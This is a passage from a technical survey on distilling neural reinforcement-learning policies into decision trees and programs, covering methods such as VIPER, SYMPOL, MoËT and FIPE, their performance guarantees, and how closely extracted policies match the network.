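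OMDT also scales poorly. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven tasks but ran out of time on the other six. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and tic-tac-toe required more than 61,000 variables. Dividing each of cart-pole's four state variables into 20 intervals would give 160,000 states, 66 times as many as tic-tac-toe. OMDT also requires the probability of every transition, while VIPER only needs a simulator.

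### Training trees by gradient

Gradient methods train large networks efficiently, but they can't directly train a tree with hard yes-or-no tests, because a slight change in a threshold usually changes no action and the gradient is then zero. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* introduces SYMPOL, a method that avoids this problem. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every variable. When the tree acts, the node tests only the variable with the highest score and rounds the result to yes or no. When the algorithm computes gradients, it ignores the rounding and treats the test as a smooth curve, so the tree can learn with PPO as a network does. A separate network estimates values during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

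Training a tree this way is unstable because a new test at the root can send most states down different branches. SYMPOL therefore collects more steps before each update as training goes on, eventually 128 times as many as at the start.

The following returns are averages over 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs. The distilled trees come from the DAgger-style method without weights:

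| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled, depth 5 | Distilled, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed. The distilled trees averaged about 60 nodes at depth 5 and 292 at depth 8. For trees of roughly equal size, direct training did much better than distillation on pendulum and lunar lander, and slightly worse on mountain car. Results were also mixed on grid worlds. In one with a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the network 0.760, and the two distilled trees 0.458 and 0.799. In several others, distillation did about as well as SYMPOL, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* attributes this to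 their simpler and less random dynamics.

The experiments also measure the loss in return between training and use, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. The drop from the network to the distilled tree was 3.4 at depth 5 and 2.5 at depth 8, while SYMPOL's value was close to zero.

SYMPOL trains and deploys the same tree, so its loss from training to testing was bound to be close to zero. A bad tree would also score zero if it performed equally badly in both. On lunar lander, SYMPOL had almost no loss by this measure, but its return was 298 below the network's. With a much larger limit of 1,024 leaves, Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree earned 233 on a version of that task. The case for direct training is therefore strongest when the tree has to be small.

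### What distillation still offers

Direct methods give up the network's main practical advantage, which is that it has already solved the task. Without the network's guidance, the racing search described earlier found no program that could finish a lap of Aalborg. Direct methods also need a reward to optimize. The basic DAgger loop can distil a network in a simulator without a reward, although it needs some other way to choose the best student.

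PROPEL avoids a blind search through programs, but it trains a new network and runs a new imitation loop in every cycle. This is reasonable for someone who wants the best readable controller and can choose how to train it, but it is of little use for finding out what an existing network does.

In PotholeWorld, the tree that always stays in lane 1 earns about 90% of an optimal network's return, but it never chooses the same action as that network in any state. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would wrongly conclude that the network avoids potholes by driving in the safe lane.

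A tree trained directly can still reveal a flaw in the task. In one grid world, SYMPOL's tree showed that the agent had learned to follow a wall instead of looking for the goal, which worked only because the goal never moved. Networks trained on the same task failed in the same way when the goal moved, but establishing this required separate tests.

PROPEL can also start from an existing network. Its first program is then an ordinary distillation of that network, and each later program imitates a new teacher that may behave differently.

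## Which performance guarantees hold for trees and programs

The guarantees for DAgger and Q-DAgger combine two claims. The first bounds how far a trained student's performance falls below its teacher's, based on the mistakes the student makes in the states it visits. This bound holds for any tree or program because the proof assumes nothing about the student's form. The second claim is that the training loop will produce a student that makes few such mistakes. The proof of this claim requires conditions that trees and programs do not meet.

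### Judging a finished student

Suppose a cart-pole tree runs for T = 200 steps per episode and disagrees with the network in 2% of the states it visits, or four times per episode on average. What this means for the return depends on what a disagreement costs:

| Cost of a disagreement | Calculation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 (u = 1) | 1 × 200 × 0.02 | at most 4 |
| At most 200 (u = 200) | 200 × 200 × 0.02 | at most 800 |
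| 0.1 each time | 0.1 × 200 × 0.02 | 0.4 |

The first two rows use the bound from Ross and colleagues, uTε. The bound in the second row is vacuous because an episode offers only 200 in reward. The third row uses the shortfall identity, which replaces the most reward a mistake could lose with the average reward lost per mistake the tree actually makes. Applying it requires either the network's Q-values or a simulator that can force each action on which the tree and network disagree, then let the network finish the episode.

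Programs that output a number, such as the racing controllers, hardly ever match the network's output exactly, so their disagreement rate is close to 100%. This makes the bound uTε useless for them, but the identity still applies.

Anyone who can run a student to count its disagreements can usually also add up its rewards, which gives the return directly without requiring u. The bound is more useful when the simulator has no reward, or as a guide to how to train a student.

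### What Q-DAgger's proof requires

Stated in full, the Q-DAgger guarantee from Bastani and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the N students satisfies

shortfall ≤ Tε_N + Õ(1), if N is on the order of ℓ_max² T² log(1/δ).

Here ℓ_max is the largest weighted loss that any student can have in any state, and the tilde means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. The proof inserts the weighted loss into an existing result for DAgger, which bounds the best student's average loss per step by

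ε_N + γ_N + 2ℓ_max(1 + T)/N + ℓ_max √(2 log(1/δ) / (mN)),

where γ_N is the learner's average regret and m is the number of episodes per round. The third term allows for the first round, when the teacher is in control. The fourth allows for chance in which episodes come up. Multiplying the whole expression by T gives the shortfall.

These terms are large for the number of rounds people use in practice. VIPER's Pong experiment had 80 rounds of 10 episodes. For a 200-step task with the same numbers of rounds and episodes, δ = 0.05 and ℓ_max = 1, the third term alone allows a shortfall of about 1,000. That term looks loose, because the teacher controls only one round in 80, and a more careful count might shrink it by a factor of about T. The fourth term allows another 17, which would be tolerable. But if one wrong push can lose the whole episode, ℓ_max is 200 and the fourth term grows to about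 3,500. The bound after 80 rounds would then be useless even for a student that meets all the theorem's conditions.

Decision trees do not meet the conditions for DAgger's performance guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner's average regret, γ_N, shrinks roughly as 1/N, which Ross and colleagues link to strongly convex losses. When a threshold in a tree moves, the number of disagreements with the neural policy stays constant and then jumps, so this loss is not convex. Trees also have no natural average, for example when one tests a pole's angle at the root and another tests its velocity. Bastani and colleagues say that no online learner has the required guarantee for trees, and they call their refitting step a "heuristic".

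CART causes a separate problem. DAgger's learner is supposed to pick the student that best fits all the data so far, but CART can miss that student even when the data is fixed, as it did on Vos and Verwer's XOR task. Suppose the best small tree is wrong on 1% of the stored states and CART's tree is wrong on 3%. If the same gap recurs in every round, averaging over rounds doesn't reduce it, and it adds four disagreements per 200-step episode. An exact solver would remove this gap on small problems, but the loss would still not be convex.

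A NeurIPS reviewer of Bastani and colleagues' paper found the proof unclear and asked how VIPER's heuristics affect the theorem and whether the result applies to continuous states. The paper acknowledges the issue with the heuristics but gives no bound for VIPER's trees. It also defines everything with sums over states, although cart-pole and Pong have continuous ones. This is probably the smaller problem, since integrals could replace the sums.

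A second reviewer asked which tasks have critical states. This matters because Q-DAgger's bound is better than DAgger's only when mistakes do more harm in some states than in others. If every mistake does the same harm u, every state has weight u, and the two bounds are the same.

### Whether a learner restricted to trees can avoid regret

In ordinary online classification, a learner can often avoid regret despite a non-convex loss by choosing among its candidates at random. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that random choice does not guarantee this in imitation learning. For every horizon of three or more steps, there is a task, a teacher and a class of students for which any learner that plays one student per round has regret proportional to N, even if it chooses that student at random. Its average regret therefore never approaches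 zero.

In their construction, every student has a loss of at least (T − 1)/T on its own states, while the best fixed student in hindsight has an average loss of at most 1/2. An invented example with two students, "always left" and "always right", gives the same figures. The first step leads into a left or a right branch, where the student stays until the end. The teacher goes left at the first step, then right at every step in the left branch and left at every step in the right branch.

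"Always left" enters the left branch, "always right" enters the right branch, and each is wrong at every later step. Each would have been right in the other's branch, so DAgger keeps switching between them. With T = 10, each student is wrong in at least 90% of its own states, but if the rounds alternate, "always left" is wrong in only 45% of all the states gathered. Under DAgger's theorem, some student's loss on its own states should come close to ε_N, which is 0.45 here, but no student's loss does.

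Both students are trees with a single leaf. A tree that tests only whether the state is in the left branch would copy this teacher exactly. Li and Zhang's theorem therefore shows that the guarantee can fail for some class of students, but not that it fails for CART trees on cart-pole. A small tree could still plausibly cycle in the same way, by preventing falls to the left while causing more falls to the right.

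Li and Zhang solve this by mixing students within an episode, drawing one at random at every step. In the example, choosing the student with a fair coin at each step matches the teacher's action half the time in either branch, so the loss falls to 0.5. Drawing one student for the whole episode would not help, since each is wrong in its own branch. Mixing works because, for a given set of states, the mixture's loss is a weighted average of the students' losses. The loss is therefore linear in the weights, so standard methods can keep the total regret to the order of √N.

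The simplest of these methods keep a separate weight for every student. This is infeasible for trees, since even the class of eight-leaf cart-pole trees described earlier has about 4 × 10²⁰ members. Li and Zhang instead add randomly generated examples to several copies of the data, find the best student for each copy, and average the results. Their method needs a routine that always finds the best student in the class, which CART does not guarantee. It also needs a reasonably small set of states on which any two students differ at least once, and such a set may not exist for trees with finely spaced thresholds.

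When these conditions hold, mixing restores the guarantee, but the output is a group of trees with one drawn at random at each step. This loses much of what makes a single tree attractive, because a person would have to read many trees and a proof would have to cover every sequence of draws.

### Finding the good student

Both theorems guarantee only that at least one of the N students is good. Ross and colleagues note that the same guarantee holds for a student drawn at random from the sequence, but only on average, so an individual draw can be poor. In practice, people pick the student with the highest average return in test runs, and that average tends to overestimate its true return. Suppose 80 trees all have a true return of 400, and each test average has a standard error of 20. The highest average will typically be close to 450. One should therefore test the chosen tree again on new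 episodes before reporting its return.

Many users skip this step and return the last student because it has trained on the most data. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, show that the last student can be the worst. They study AggreVaTe, a relative of DAgger that trains on the cost of each action under the teacher.

In their example, an episode has two steps and the student outputs the same number x at both. The first output moves the system from 0 to a new state, θx. The teacher would now output the state itself, so the student's cost is (θx − x)². The best student outputs 0 and has no cost. In each new round, the best fit to all the data is the average of the states reached so far. With θ = 10 and a first student of x = 1, this gives:

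| Round | Student's output x | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 |

Each student chases states that the next student will push further away. With θ below 1, the outputs shrink towards 0.

In general, θ measures how much the visited states change when the student changes, divided by how sharply the loss curves. Cheng and Boots prove that the students converge if θ is below 1. After N rounds, the last student's extra loss then falls as N^(2(θ − 1)), which can be slow. At θ = 0.9, a thousand rounds reduce it only to about a quarter of its initial value.

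Their proof also requires strong convexity, so it does not cover trees. Trees may well be harder to stabilize, because a small change in the data can change the test at the root and lead the student to quite different states. Returning the last student, as Kohler and colleagues do, is therefore risky, though their results suggest that it often worked.

Cheng and Boots offer two ways to stabilize the loop. The first is to let the teacher share control permanently. At θ = 2 and T = 200, their formula requires the teacher to choose the action in more than 99.6% of steps, which leaves few states that reflect the student's mistakes. The second is to give states from the teacher's own runs a fixed share of the training loss. Plain DAgger keeps its first batch of teacher data, but that batch's share shrinks with every round. A fixed share would be easy to add when fitting trees, but nobody has proved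 that it stabilizes the loop for them.

### When no student can copy the network

More rounds reduce the regret of a no-regret learner, and more episodes reduce the sampling error. Neither removes ε_N when the student is too small to copy the network. Cloning has a similar floor. Foster and colleagues give a bound for cloning a deterministic teacher with a misspecified class, which up to a constant factor is

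shortfall ≤ RT × (log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε_apx).

R is the range of the total reward, n is the number of recorded episodes, and ε_apx is the lowest disagreement rate that any allowed student achieves on the teacher's states. With R = T = 200 and ε_apx = 0.1%, the last term of the bound is 40, no matter how many episodes are recorded. Foster and colleagues say the bound is tight in general, so the linear growth they proved for students that can copy the teacher does not extend to small trees.

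Linear growth can be recovered under a stricter measure of misspecification, the χ² divergence between whole episodes of teacher and student. For an ordinary tree, this divergence is infinite if the tree disagrees with the network in any state the network can reach, because the tree then gives the network's episode a probability of zero. A tree with action probabilities in its leaves avoids this but must still be extremely accurate. If it gives the network's action a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, the divergence is about 6.5, and the bound exceeds the whole range of the reward. Reducing the divergence to 0.1 would require a probability above 0.9995. The formula no longer contains the horizon, but longer episodes make a small divergence harder to achieve.

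Whether DAgger's bound, uTε_N, is lower than RTε_apx depends on the two errors as well as on u and R. Li and Zhang set out a similar comparison, with a factor of T² in front of cloning's error and uT in front of the error for their querying methods. The error ε_apx is taken over the teacher's states, while ε_N is taken over the states of whichever students the loop produces. ε_N can be the larger of the two, as in the earlier cart-pole comparison. It can also be smaller if the students avoid a region where the teacher is hard to copy, much as the small tree in the frozen-lake task stayed out of one side of the grid. Knowing that u is smaller than R is therefore not enough to show that querying has the lower bound, and both errors have to be measured for each task.

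Both formulas also compare the student with the teacher rather than with the best student of the allowed size. When ε_N is large, the student can be far worse than the best small tree, as in PotholeWorld, where imitation cannot produce the best single-leaf tree.

### Learning which mistakes are costly

A student that cannot avoid mistakes should make the least harmful ones, but recordings of the teacher do not show which those are. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that the student must interact with the environment. In recordings of cart-pole, a wrong label at a pole angle of two degrees looks no worse than one at nine degrees. Only running the tree shows that the first mistake is harmless and the second ends the episode. Plain DAgger runs the tree but may still count the second mistake as a single disagreement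 with the teacher, so the loop also needs Q-values or a comparison of returns.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study inverse reinforcement learning without querying the teacher. An algorithm infers possible rewards from recordings, and the student then practises on those rewards. The researchers show that if the student practises on the teacher's states, misspecification adds at most Tε_Π to the shortfall, where ε_Π is the improvement that the class of students can miss in the worst case over rewards and current policies. Rewards add up to at most T in their setting, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1.

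They also question whether the student should train on the teacher's states. A humanoid robot might learn to put a ball through a basketball hoop when training starts it near the rim, but this training is wasted if the robot cannot jump that high. It would do better to practise on states that a good policy within its abilities would reach. Similarly, a tree with few leaves would do better to train on states from students that already perform fairly well than on states that only the network reaches.

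Finding the best student in a misspecified class can still be very hard. A theorem by Jia and colleagues, restated by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, shows that for any class size up to 2^T, there are tasks in which the number of queries needed to find a nearly optimal student is proportional to the number of students. This holds whether the learner queries the teacher's Q-values or a simulator. Q-values therefore do not guarantee an efficient search for the best small tree. The proof uses worst-case tasks, and real control tasks have far more structure, but no theorem for VIPER uses that structure.

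A better guarantee is possible if computing time does not matter. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that uses known environment dynamics to choose the student whose states and actions are distributed most like the teacher's. The student's shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon, even under misspecification. But the method compares every pair of students, which is infeasible for 4 × 10²⁰ trees.

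### Tasks in which interaction provably helps

Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which querying has a large, provable advantage that does not depend on long episodes. The first task has only two steps. In step one, the teacher chooses its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state in a complicated way. Let K be the complexity of this behaviour, which can be arbitrarily large. Any offline method that must output a student from the class needs on the order of K episodes to come reasonably close to the teacher's return, because it has to learn the teacher's behaviour in the first step.

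DAgger can recover the full return without learning the correct first action. After a mistake at step one, it queries the teacher at step two and learns a simple correction. The number of episodes needed is independent of K and depends only on the desired probability of success.

In a second two-step task, a student that has both interaction and the teacher's Q-values again matches the teacher's return after a few episodes. With only recordings annotated with Q-values, or with queries that return only actions, it needs on the order of K episodes.

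Real tasks do not always fit this division. On Pong, for example, Li and colleagues' method used Q-values well enough that it did not need episodes played by the tree itself.

The two constructions assume a teacher that acts at random and a class of students that contains that teacher. Usually, neither condition holds when a small tree copies a network whose randomness is turned off. Foster and colleagues call the first example "somewhat contrived", but it still gives good reason to expect querying to help small trees. A tree may have too few leaves to copy every detail of the network's behaviour but enough to learn how to recover from the resulting mistakes.

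A third construction contains a state in which the teacher's action reveals which of two policies it follows. The teacher never visits this state, so both cloning and DAgger miss it. A method that deliberately visits it identifies the teacher's policy almost at once. If the teacher is a neural network, one could query it about that state without visiting the state, provided one knew which state to query.

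### Return and agreement

The final bounds for DAgger and Q-DAgger limit how much return the student loses, so they are weak evidence that it behaves like the teacher. DAgger's proof also shows that, under the convexity conditions, some student disagrees with the teacher in at most about ε_N of the states that the student itself visits. Q-DAgger's proof does not bound disagreement. For example, a weighted loss of 0.002 per step limits the shortfall in return over 200 steps to 0.4, but a student can have that loss by making mistakes of weight 0.1 in 2% of its states or of weight 0.002 in all of them.

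Neither theorem bounds disagreement on the states the network visits when it is in control, which matter most for a surrogate.

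## How closely extracted policies match the network

How often a tree and its network choose different actions depends partly on the network's decision boundary, the line or surface in the state space where its action switches. If the boundary is slanted, an ordinary tree can only approximate it with a staircase.

### Copying a diagonal boundary

Suppose a state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the network pushes left if the second number is larger than the first and right otherwise. Its boundary is the diagonal of a unit square. The closest staircase with k steps has steps of equal width, each crossing the diagonal at its midpoint. Every step leaves two small triangles in which the tree and the network disagree. Their short sides are 1/(2k) long, so each has an area of 1/(8k²), and the 2k triangles add up to

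2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

If the states are spread evenly over the square, this area is the disagreement rate. Agreement of 99% therefore takes 25 steps, and 99.9% takes 250. Each step needs two leaves, so the trees have 50 and 500 leaves. An oblique tree could copy the same network exactly with one test.

More variables make the problem worse. With four, as in cart-pole, the tree has to fit boxes along a slanted three-dimensional surface. Halving the sides of the boxes halves the disagreement but takes about eight times as many boxes.

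However, these disagreements often reduce the return only slightly. If a network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, the actions on either side of a boundary have equal Q-values there, so choosing the wrong one nearby loses little. If the loss grows in proportion to the distance from the diagonal, the average loss over the square is proportional to 1/k². Doubling the number of steps then halves the disagreement but quarters the lost return, so a tree can come close to the network's return long before it matches the network's actions. This argument fails where Q-values change abruptly, such as beside an obstacle, where a slight change in position can make a safe move cause a crash.

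### Where the steps go

The training data determines which part of the diagonal gets the steps. Suppose the network stays inside a small square in the middle, with sides of 0.2, while poor students wander over the whole unit square. Two trees have 25 steps each. One spreads them evenly along the diagonal, and the other puts them all inside the small square. Their disagreement rates are:

| Tree | On the network's states | On states from the whole square |
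|---|---|---|
| Steps spread evenly | 5% | 1% |
| Steps all in the small square | 1% | 16% |

The first tree is like one trained with DAgger on the states that poor students visit, and the second is like one trained by behavioral cloning. A real DAgger tree would probably fall between the two, because later students tend to stay closer to the network's states. Both trees could be accurately reported as having 99% agreement with the network, but on different states. The second tree better approximates the network in normal operation, but the first is more likely to recover from its own mistakes.

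### Adding slanted boundaries

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) tested VIPER on a grid world where the best policy goes left in every cell below a diagonal and right in every cell above it. VIPER copied this policy exactly on grids from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, but its tree grew from 9 nodes to 21 because it represented the diagonal as a staircase.

Their alternative, a mixture of expert trees, needed three nodes at every size. A gate divides the state space with straight cuts at any angle, and each region has its own small tree. Training alternates between fitting the trees and adjusting the gate. During training, a state can belong partly to several trees and counts towards each in proportion. In the most readable version, only the tree with the highest gate score chooses the action.

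On the 200-step cart-pole, the best mixture had two trees with a single leaf each, so the gate did all the work. It amounts to this program:

```
score = 2.18 * position + 7.22 * velocity
      + 20.64 * angle + 25.33 * angular_velocity
if score > -1: push right
else:          push left
```

On CartPole, the MoËT student trained by Vasic and colleagues chose the network's action more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6. They do not specify whose episodes the states came from. Both students earned the full reward of 200. If the 97% refers to the tree's own episodes, the tree made about six pushes per episode that the network would not have made, and none of them reduced its reward.

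On a lunar-landing task, the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, while the network scored only 191. The mixtures outperformed the network even though they agreed with it more often than the VIPER trees did. Vasic and colleagues picked these mixtures and trees from many training runs, but when they tested them again, the mixtures still beat the trees in most cases.

### Agreement rates beside returns

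The gate removes a limit on what a tree can represent. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, blame the training objective instead, arguing that VIPER produces poor explanations because it favours reward over agreement with the network. VIPER's weights can have this effect on a tree with too few leaves, which will tend to disagree with the network where doing so loses little reward.

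Their method, FIPE, makes agreement part of the score. After each round, it fits a new tree and compares it with the old one using

return − η × (network's probability for the action − tree's probability)²,

where η sets the price of disagreement. It keeps the tree with the higher score. It also maintains a ranked list of at most ten trees and tests them briefly after each round, which avoids having to test a large collection at the end.

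Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the 3m task, three marines fight three others, and in 8m, eight fight eight. They ran each method ten times and tested the policy from each run for 20 episodes. Besides trees, they used FIPE to train a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the network's action from similar stored states, and a support vector machine (SVM), which can separate actions without cutting the state space into boxes.

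| Student | Agreement, 3m | Wins, 3m | Agreement, 8m | Wins, 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest neighbour | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE SVM | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Their formula averages agreement over the network's states, but their description of the test episodes leaves it unclear which policy was in control.

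The results for 3m support their argument, since VIPER's tree won as often as DAgger's but agreed with the network less often. In 8m, the two trees agreed with the network equally often, but VIPER's almost never won. Liu and colleagues suggest that VIPER discards too many useful samples in complex battles, so it handles rare situations badly. Their suggestion helps explain the lost battles but does less to support the claim that VIPER trades agreement for reward.

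The 8m results also show that agreement rate can be a poor predictor of performance. Three students agreed with the network in about 77% of states, but they won 0.7%, 22.8% and 78.8% of their battles. This may be because a few critical states decide most battles.

FIPE's trees did better than the other trees on both measures, but FIPE selects its trees using a score that includes the return. The improvement in wins may therefore come from repeated testing and selection rather than from the penalty on disagreement.

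Another way to improve agreement is to choose queries close to the network's boundaries. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, do this for Atari games, where an image-processing network first reduces each screen to 16 numbers. Their method works as follows:

1. Record states from 1,000 of the network's episodes.
2. For each state, compute how much each of the 16 numbers contributed to the network's choice. These contributions are called Shapley values, and they average the effect of adding one number to every possible combination of the others.
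3. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, grouping those with similar contributions.
4. For each pair of clusters, find a state about equally far from both centres, and ask the network for its action there.
5. Fit a tree or a regression formula to these labelled states.

An earlier version of SILVER inferred the labels from the clusters. That can work with two actions, but with many actions a state may lie near several clusters. Qian and Zhao therefore query the network for the labels.

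The 9 actions in Ms. Pac-Man give 36 pairs, and the 18 in Road Runner give 153. These are very small training sets for placing boundaries in 16 dimensions, and they contain no states from the student's own episodes. A regression formula for Ms. Pac-Man matched its network's actions 82.9% of the time but played much worse than the network. A tree for Road Runner matched only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than its network. Qian and Zhao averaged these rates over 100 episodes but didn't specify which policy played them. Some mismatches may not matter, since different joystick commands can sometimes have the same effect.

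Qian and Zhao also asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's. Someone who read the tree perfectly would therefore predict the network's action only as often as the tree and network agree. The tree also doesn't show how the image-processing network produces the 16 numbers, which Qian and Zhao acknowledge have no clear meaning.

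### A smoother driver than its teacher

All these agreement rates come from tasks the network had trained on. The student's behavior can differ much more from the network's when the task changes, as it did in the racing experiments by Verma and colleagues.

Their program drove differently from the network even on its training tracks. The standard deviation of the steering over a race was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. A plot of the steering over part of a race also shows the program making much smaller corrections. Verma and colleagues credit the smoother steering to the sketch, which restricts the program to PID controllers. Extraction does not always make control smoother, since the pendulum tree described earlier chattered where its network was smooth.

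The steering standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.60 come from each driver's own race, so part of the gap may arise because a jerky driver gets into positions that need larger corrections. If both drivers had faced the same states, these figures would mean that their steering had a root-mean-square difference of at least 0.47, an average that gives large differences extra weight.

Verma and colleagues then moved both drivers to unfamiliar tracks. The program finished on all four, and the network crashed on all four:

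| Training track | New track | Program's lap time | Network's distance before crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | 1:40.57 | 1,608 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 1:51.59 | 1,902 m |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:16.68 | 1,688 m |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19.77 | 3,232 m |

Another test randomly blocked the sensors for engine speed and track position. These two were chosen because the program depends on them, which should have put it at a disadvantage. With each sensor blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 m on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, while the network drove 21 m. On Aalborg, the distances were 1,477 m and 71 m. At a blocking rate of 90%, neither got further than 300 m on either track, but the program drove more than ten times as far as the network.

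The program drives better than the network in these conditions, but it predicts the network's behaviour poorly. Anyone relying on it would have wrongly expected the network to finish all four new tracks and cope with an unreliable sensor.

The program may have finished the new tracks because it drove more slowly than the network. Rajabpour and colleagues' results with slower-driving networks support this explanation. If it is right, a closer copy of the original network would probably have crashed too.

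The PROPEL experiments fit this explanation. Verma and colleagues found that trees transferred better than networks but worse than programs, and that the trees were faster than the programs on every training track. But the trees could represent more complicated policies than the programs, so they may also have overfitted more.

The TORCS simulator is not deterministic even with a fixed random seed, so two runs of the same policy can produce different laps. Measuring agreement between the program and the network therefore requires comparing the actions they choose in the same recorded states rather than their laps.

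### Editing a tree after extraction

The racing program differed from its network because of the restrictions Verma and colleagues placed on it and the way they searched for it. In *MSVIPER*, Roth, Liang and colleagues (2022) extract trees for robot navigation and then deliberately edit individual nodes to remove unwanted behaviour without retraining.

MSVIPER extends VIPER by collecting data from several scenarios, such as rooms with fixed obstacles and rooms with moving people. According to the published algorithm, the network controls the robot during data collection, so this version has no on-policy querying. In an obstacle-avoidance task, MSVIPER's 411-node tree earned a reward of 0.30 per step, compared with 0.29 for the network and 0.23 for a 2,651-node tree that VIPER trained in a single scenario. In a harder task of finding and following a person, MSVIPER's tree earned only 0.19,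 compared with 0.464 for the network.

Roth and colleagues edit the tree to remove faults such as freezing, in which a robot surrounded by obstacles stops and never moves again. Their procedure checks every leaf whose action is "stop". If the leaf covers situations in which the obstacles are standing still, the procedure replaces "stop" with a turn away from the side with more obstacles. Changing 12 of a tree's 319 nodes this way reduced freezing from 100% of trials to 5%.

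The second fault is oscillation, in which the robot keeps turning left and right. The procedure runs the tree and records which leaves are active when this happens. If a leaf is active only during oscillation, the procedure replaces its action with a slower one. Otherwise, it adds a test to the leaf that separates the oscillating states from the rest, and slows the robot only in the oscillating states. Changing 11 of 1,429 nodes reduced a measure of oscillation from 96% to 6%. The gains on rough outdoor ground were much smaller. Changing one node of a 17-node tree reduced a measure of vibration from 0.53 to 0.48.

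The share of a tree's nodes that changed is a poor measure of how much its behaviour changed. A robot that freezes at step 20 of a 200-step episode spends 90% of the episode in the same situation, where a single leaf probably determines its action. Changing that leaf affects most of the episode, even though the leaf is a tiny part of the tree.

These edits may not always move the tree away from the network. If the network freezes too, removing "stop" lowers their agreement. But Roth and colleagues found that some trees did not freeze, including one trained on 1,000 samples, so extraction may have introduced some of the faults. In that case, an edit might bring the tree closer to the network. Querying the network in the states that reach each edited leaf would show whether the edit raised or lowered agreement. Either way, agreement rates and returns measured before the edit no longer apply.

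### Stopping when the environment changes

Editing requires someone to notice a fault first. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), considers a student that stops by itself when its training data no longer determines what the teacher would do. Its main example is a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then encounters a blizzard.

The student gets two kinds of recording. In the training environment, it sees the teacher's states and actions. In the new environment, where the same actions may have different effects, it sees only the states that the teacher visits. It then has to meet two conditions:

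- Completeness: it rarely stops in the training environment.
- Soundness: in the new environment, the cost it incurs before stopping is hardly higher than the teacher's cost up to the same stopping rule.

A student that always stopped would be sound but useless, and one that never stopped would be complete but possibly dangerous.

SeqRejectron relies on the fact that many students can fit the same data. In cart-pole, dozens of trees might match every recorded push near the upright position but choose different actions when the pole tilts nine degrees. The algorithm runs one of these trees as the student, uses a few others as validators, and stops the student as soon as a validator would choose a different action.

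Twenty validators are enough to keep late stops to about 5% of the recorded test episodes, even if there are 4 × 10²⁰ possible trees and however long the episodes are. If K validators and one further tree are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the further tree has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the first of them to disagree with the running tree. A game-theoretic argument turns this into a guarantee for any tree that fits the data, including the unknown one that matches the teacher.

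Even with enough validators, the student still needs plenty of training data. By the counting argument from the case for cloning, an eight-leaf cart-pole tree that fits 1,000 training episodes may disagree with the network in up to 5% of new ones. For one running tree and 20 validators, these limits add up to more than 100%, so they don't rule out the student stopping in every episode. With 100,000 training episodes, the limit falls to about 0.05% per tree, and the student would stop in at most about 1% of episodes like those in training.

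For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the stopping rate and the extra cost both shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where n is the number of episodes of each kind. The horizon affects this rate only through the largest total cost an episode can have. If each step were checked separately, the number of episodes needed would grow with the square of the horizon, even when that total cost stays small.

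This guarantee assumes that some allowed student copies the teacher exactly. If none does, there may be no tree that fits all the training labels, which would leave no validators to choose from. Goel and colleagues handle this case by penalizing disagreement with the labels instead of forbidding it. The guarantee then weakens in proportion to how badly the student class fits the teacher.

In distillation, the teacher network can usually label states from the new environment too, so one can compare the tree with it directly instead of relying on validators. Validators are more useful when only recordings remain, or when the network is too slow to run alongside the tree.

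Soundness is also relative to the teacher, which may do badly in the new environment. On Alpine 2, the racing network crashed after 1,688 m. A student that copied it perfectly and never stopped would be sound by this definition but would crash at about the same place.

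## What a proof about the extracted policy says about the network

Returns and agreement rates come from sampled episodes, so they can miss a failure that happens from only a few starting states. A proof covers every starting state in a chosen set. Proofs about a tree or a short program are much easier to find than proofs about a network, which is why Bastani and colleagues extracted trees. But a proof about the tree applies to the network only as far as someone can show that the two behave alike.

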